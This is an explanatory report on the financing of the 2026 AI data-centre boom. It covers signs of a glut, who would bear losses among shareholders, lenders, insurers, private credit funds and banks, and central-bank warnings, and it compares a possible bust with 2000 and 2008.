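There was little sign of a glut of computing capacity by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic paid significantly more for computing on short-term contracts than on long-term ones, which suggests that spare capacity was hard to find. If companies had built too much, the owners of idle chips would probably have offered short-term deals at a discount, so a fall in short-term prices below long-term ones would be one of the first signs of a glut.

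David Lefkowitz, head of US equities at UBS Global Wealth Management, said in June that recent news had given investors "more confidence in the return prospects". Anthropic's second-quarter results, reported later, supported him. *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (Evans, 2026) argued that people who warn of a bubble ignore how many kinds of companies buy cloud computing. Microsoft's contracted revenue grew 25% even excluding OpenAI, according to Tunguz, and about 2,600 of Google Cloud's customers each used at least 100bn tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) in a year.

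Companies can also slow their spending. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company could buy fewer chips, its largest expense, if demand changed. That makes a glut less likely than in the railway age, when a half-built line was of little use. But companies can cut only future orders, not contracts they have already signed.

Sceptics say today's shortage proves little, because much of the capacity companies ordered in 2026 has not opened yet. Jordan Chalfin of CreditSights said in June that "overbuild risk isn't going away", and the shortage may add to that risk by encouraging every company to order more. Nearly half of Microsoft's $678bn of contracted revenue also depends on OpenAI, which Tunguz described as paying with money raised in capital markets instead of profits.

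A bust could be some years away even if the sceptics are right. The Information's senior finance editor argued in 2025 that most of the companies could afford their payments for several years even if growth slowed, but that a "spectacular bust later this decade" was still possible.

The evidence so far supports the optimists about the data centres already running. It is much less clear that the next ones will do as well, because spending rises each year, and with it the revenue needed to pay investors back. Under the worked example's assumptions, the $300bn that Alphabet is expected to spend in 2027 would require about $94bn of additional yearly revenue, one and a half times what Google Cloud added in the past year.

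## Who would lose money if the buildout disappointed?

Shareholders would lose the most if AI earned less than investors expect. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, so most people whose pensions hold American shares would lose money too. Lenders to CoreWeave could also lose a lot, but lenders to Alphabet would probably lose little.

### The order of losses

A failed company first pays its senior lenders, who often hold collateral such as chips or buildings. Whatever is left goes to junior lenders, then owners of preferred stock, and finally ordinary shareholders, so ordinary shareholders are the first to lose money.

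Suppose a company buys data centres for $100bn, using $40bn from shareholders, $20bn from junior lenders and $40bn from senior lenders. It later fails, and the data centres sell for less:

| Data centres sell for | Shareholders lose | Junior lenders lose | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80bn | $20bn | nothing | nothing |
| $50bn | $40bn | $10bn | nothing |
| $30bn | $40bn | $20bn | $10bn |

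A guarantee such as Broadcom's in the Anthropic chip deal adds another layer of protection for the senior lenders.

Investors can also lose money without any company failing. If a bond's price falls, bondholders can wait to be repaid as long as the borrower keeps paying, but shares have no repayment date.

### Why Alphabet's bondholders are safer than CoreWeave's

If customers cut their AI spending so sharply that cloud companies lost half their revenue, Google Cloud would lose about $61bn of revenue a year at the third quarter's rate. Even if none of its costs fell, Alphabet's operations would still generate about $119bn of cash a year, mostly from advertising. Interest on the $80bn of bonds it sold in 2026 would cost about $4bn a year at 5%.

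Alphabet would have to cut its building plans, and it would still owe money on the chips, power and leases it had already committed to. Its shareholders would bear most of that cost. Its shares fell 12.6% in one day in October on much milder news.

CoreWeave has no advertising business to fall back on. At the end of March, its debt carried interest of about $2.3bn a year, slightly more than the cash it held.

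CoreWeave's contracts would delay the damage, because customers have to pay even for capacity they don't use. Meta could keep paying through a slump. CoreWeave would be in danger if weaker customers defaulted, or if contracts ended when rents were low. Investors who bought its June bonds, which have no collateral, would then be among the lenders at greatest risk.

Oracle's bondholders are somewhere in between. Oracle has a profitable software business, but about half of its contracted revenue depends on OpenAI.

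### Who owns the shares and the debt?

The table's figures for shares come from the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The figure for direct lending funds, which lend privately to companies, comes from *Progress and peril* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. EconoTimes reported the Federal Reserve's figure for banks.

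| Who could lose | What they own or have promised | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Savers in S&P 500 index funds | Shares in AI companies | About half of each fund |
| Owners of leveraged share funds in the US | Shares of all kinds, with borrowing to enlarge gains and losses | About $200bn |
| Direct lending funds | Loans to AI and information technology companies | About 15% of their portfolios |
| Banks | Exposure to AI | Nearly $1tn |
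| Broadcom | Guarantee for Anthropic's June chip deal | Up to $29bn |
| Nvidia | Guarantee for a data-centre campus in Ohio | Up to $105bn |
| Alphabet | Guarantees and similar promises | $98.5bn |

A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund has about $50,000 in AI companies. If those companies lost half their value and nothing else changed, the saver would lose $25,000. A global fund offers only some protection. US shares make up about 64% of the MSCI Global index, so about a third of a fund that tracks it is in American AI companies. These estimates use the Bank of England's definition of AI companies, which is based on the holdings of AI-focused funds and so includes businesses such as Google Search that could survive an AI slump.

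Savers' bond funds hold much less AI debt. The five hyperscalers accounted for 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt at the end of 2025. That share is growing, because they sold more than 15% of new investment-grade bonds in the first months of 2026. The share of AI debt in high-yield funds may grow faster. AI companies made up 1% of a leading high-yield index at the end of 2025, but they accounted for 41% of new high-yield borrowing in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that replaced older debt.

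Leveraged funds, which mostly belong to individual investors, can make a fall in share prices worse. Suppose a fund has $100 of investors' money and aims for twice the market's daily return, so it holds $200 of shares. If prices fall 10%, its shares are worth $180 and its investors have $80 left. To get back to holding twice its investors' money, or $160 of shares, the fund has to sell $20 worth while the market is falling. These funds are tiny compared with the roughly $15tn in ordinary exchange-traded share funds, but they all have to sell on the same days.

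SpaceX and Anthropic sold only small stakes to the public, so their founders, employees and earlier investors would bear most of any fall in the companies' value. Many of them would still have a profit.

**Insurers.** Athene, which bought some of the guaranteed notes in the Anthropic chip deal, sells annuities, which pay people an income in retirement. An insurer's own capital absorbs losses before its customers do. For example, an insurer with $100bn of assets that owes customers $92bn has $8bn of capital. If it holds $5bn of AI debt and loses a fifth of it, the $1bn loss uses up an eighth of its capital and customers lose nothing. If the chip deal failed, Athene's owner, Apollo, would suffer through both Athene's notes and the equity it supplied through Atlas SP.

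**Private credit funds.** The BIS found that direct lending funds quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

The 15% in the table probably overstates what these funds would lose in an AI slump, since it includes loans to software companies. Investors worried early in 2026 that better AI would take those companies' customers. If AI disappointed, some of the software loans might become safer while the data-centre loans became riskier.

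These funds also have a problem if their investors want their money back. Some had already limited withdrawals by July. Others sold assets to repay investors, even though their contracts didn't require it.

**Suppliers.** Chipmakers could lose money on their guarantees. The BIS was also concerned about the engineering and construction companies that build data centres. These companies have weaker finances than the hyperscalers, and some have borrowed to expand. Cancelling future projects would save a hyperscaler cash but deprive its builders of the income they need to repay their debts.

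### How banks earn fees and pass on the risk

Banks earn fees for underwriting bonds and keep little of the risk, because they resell the bonds at once. Construction loans are riskier for them because they promise the money first and look for other lenders afterwards. A 1.5% fee on a $10bn loan earns a bank $150m, but if investors will pay only 98 cents on the dollar, the bank loses $200m on the sale. Banks took this risk with Oracle's data centres and struggled to sell the loans.

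Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankernas AI-larm* that in August, banks led by Morgan Stanley planned to sell $15bn of debt for a Texas data centre that Anthropic will rent with Google's support. The banks wanted to replace their loans with bonds as soon as the developer had drawn the money, which would pass the risk to bond investors.

A bank can also keep a loan and pay someone else to cover part of the losses. This is called a synthetic risk transfer. For example, a bank with $1bn of data-centre loans might pay investors $10m a year to cover the first $100m of losses. The investors deposit the $100m in advance:

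| Loans lose | Investors pay | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| $60m | $60m | nothing |
| $250m | $100m | $150m |

The protection works well against a few small defaults, but data-centre loans are large, so a single default could use up all of it. Once the bank has bought the protection, regulators may let it hold less capital against the loans, which frees it to lend more.

Several large banks were considering such deals by the autumn:

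- HSBC was in early talks in September about a transfer covering more than $1bn of loans, 董 reported.
- Barclays wanted insurers to cover defaults on more than $10bn of AI infrastructure debt, according to Claims Journal's *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026).
- JPMorgan and Citigroup were looking for investors in November, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026).

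Even the Barclays plan is small compared with the nearly $1tn of exposure that the Federal Reserve found, so banks had probably transferred only a small part of their AI risk through these deals.

The risk usually goes to credit funds, hedge funds, pension funds and insurers, but some of it can return to banks. If a fund borrows $60m from a second bank towards its $100m deposit and then loses the whole deposit, the second bank may lose money too. The Bank of England named risk transfers as one way trouble at funds could spread back to banks, and British regulators were testing the more complex deals.

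Credit default swaps also move losses from one investor to another. A bank that has lent to a data centre can buy a swap on the tenant, such as Oracle. The swap pays out if Oracle defaults, but not if the building is late or falls in value while Oracle keeps paying its debts. St. Clair (2026) reports in *AI has taken over the CDS market* that swap trading grew rapidly in 2026, but that swaps on only a few companies accounted for the increase. Swap sellers are therefore less able to spread their risk across unrelated borrowers.

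### What central banks and international bodies said in 2026

The warnings became stronger as companies borrowed more. In January, the BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) called the risks to financial stability "moderate". It already described a tension between share prices, which reflected expectations of very high profits, and the more cautious pricing of debt.

In March, another group at the BIS described hyperscalers' leases with special-purpose vehicles as "shadow borrowing" because they resemble debt but stay mostly off the hyperscalers' balance sheets. Private funds and insurers hold much of the vehicles' debt, and banks provide the vehicles with funding lines. If a vehicle can't refinance, it may draw on its funding line just when the bank wants to lend less.

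The BIS gave its most serious warning in its annual report in June, where it worried that companies were competing for a market that only a few of them could win. If four companies compete for a market worth $100bn in profit and each spends $20bn, together they gain $20bn. If each spends $30bn, together they lose $20bn, although the winner may do very well. The BIS used a more detailed model of this kind to argue that the whole industry could lose money.

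The BIS also pointed to the canals of the 1830s, Britain's railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom. All four involved useful technology and ended in a recession. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the BIS chose booms that are famous for ending badly.

The BIS's main fear was that the prices of shares and corporate bonds would fall together. When a company's shares fall, its lenders have a smaller cushion against losses, so they demand higher interest or stop lending. Such joint falls are rare, but they happened in 2008 and March 2020. The BIS thought an AI bust could be "similarly disruptive", and that small companies that rely on private credit were among those at risk.

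In July, Bank of England staff estimated how much a disappointing buildout could hurt the British economy. They assumed that US share prices would fall 45% over six quarters and that corporate borrowing spreads would rise by 3.5 percentage points. British output fell by 2.2% in this scenario. Higher spreads caused about half of that drop and falling share prices about a third.

British banks had already passed tests at least as severe, so the Bank did not expect such a shock to make them fail. The result is less reassuring about private funds and insurers, which those tests did not cover. The scenario also assumed that government bond markets kept working normally, and the Bank said the consequences could be more serious if they didn't.

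It also raised concerns about lenders who expected repayment over more than ten years. Most of their money had paid for buildings rather than chips, but a building can become outdated too if it can't power and cool the latest chips.

*Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), another BIS publication, reported that by October companies were paying for a growing share of the buildout with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thought trouble in one market had become more likely to spread to others, and estimated the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at more than $4tn.

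Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4tn of value in the week of Anthropic's IPO, before prices partly recovered, Morningstar reported. The sell-off was larger than the index's levels on 5 November and 4 December suggest. Hedge funds made the price moves larger by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank found only limited effects on other markets. It feared that a worse fall might also force hedge funds to sell government bonds.

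### Would a bust look more like 2000 or 2008?

The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Shareholders bore most of the losses, although lenders to telecoms companies also lost heavily. Most banks survived, and the US recession of 2001 was mild.

In 2008 the banks themselves were in danger. Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, so it could be wiped out if its assets lost little more than 3% of their value. It also relied on loans that lenders could refuse to renew at a day's notice. When they refused, Lehman failed, and other banks cut their lending. US output fell by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10%.

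In the ways that most affect the size of the danger, 2026 looks more like 2000 than 2008. Most of the value at risk is in shares, and most of the largest borrowers are very profitable. AI debt is also much smaller than the debt behind the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve counted $1.1tn of public debt tied to advanced computing in October 2026, while Americans owed more than $10tn on their homes in 2008. Many AI lenders have committed their money for years, so they can't demand it back overnight.

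Some of the debt is arranged in ways that resemble 2008. Before that crisis, banks had set up separate companies to hold mortgage securities, and they had to rescue many of them when other lenders withdrew. Banks now provide funding lines to separate companies that own data centres and chips. The insurer AIG had sold protection against defaults without enough cash to cover the claims, and needed an $85bn government loan in September 2008. Broadcom, Nvidia and Alphabet have made similar large guarantees. They earn far more from their other businesses than AIG did, but Broadcom and Nvidia would have to pay out when their own sales were falling.

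Debt could also fund a larger share of the buildout. In December 2025, analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend less than $600bn in 2028, but by July 2026 they expected more than $1tn, according to the Bank of England. Morgan Stanley estimated that debt could supply more than half of the outside money for data centres between 2026 and 2028.
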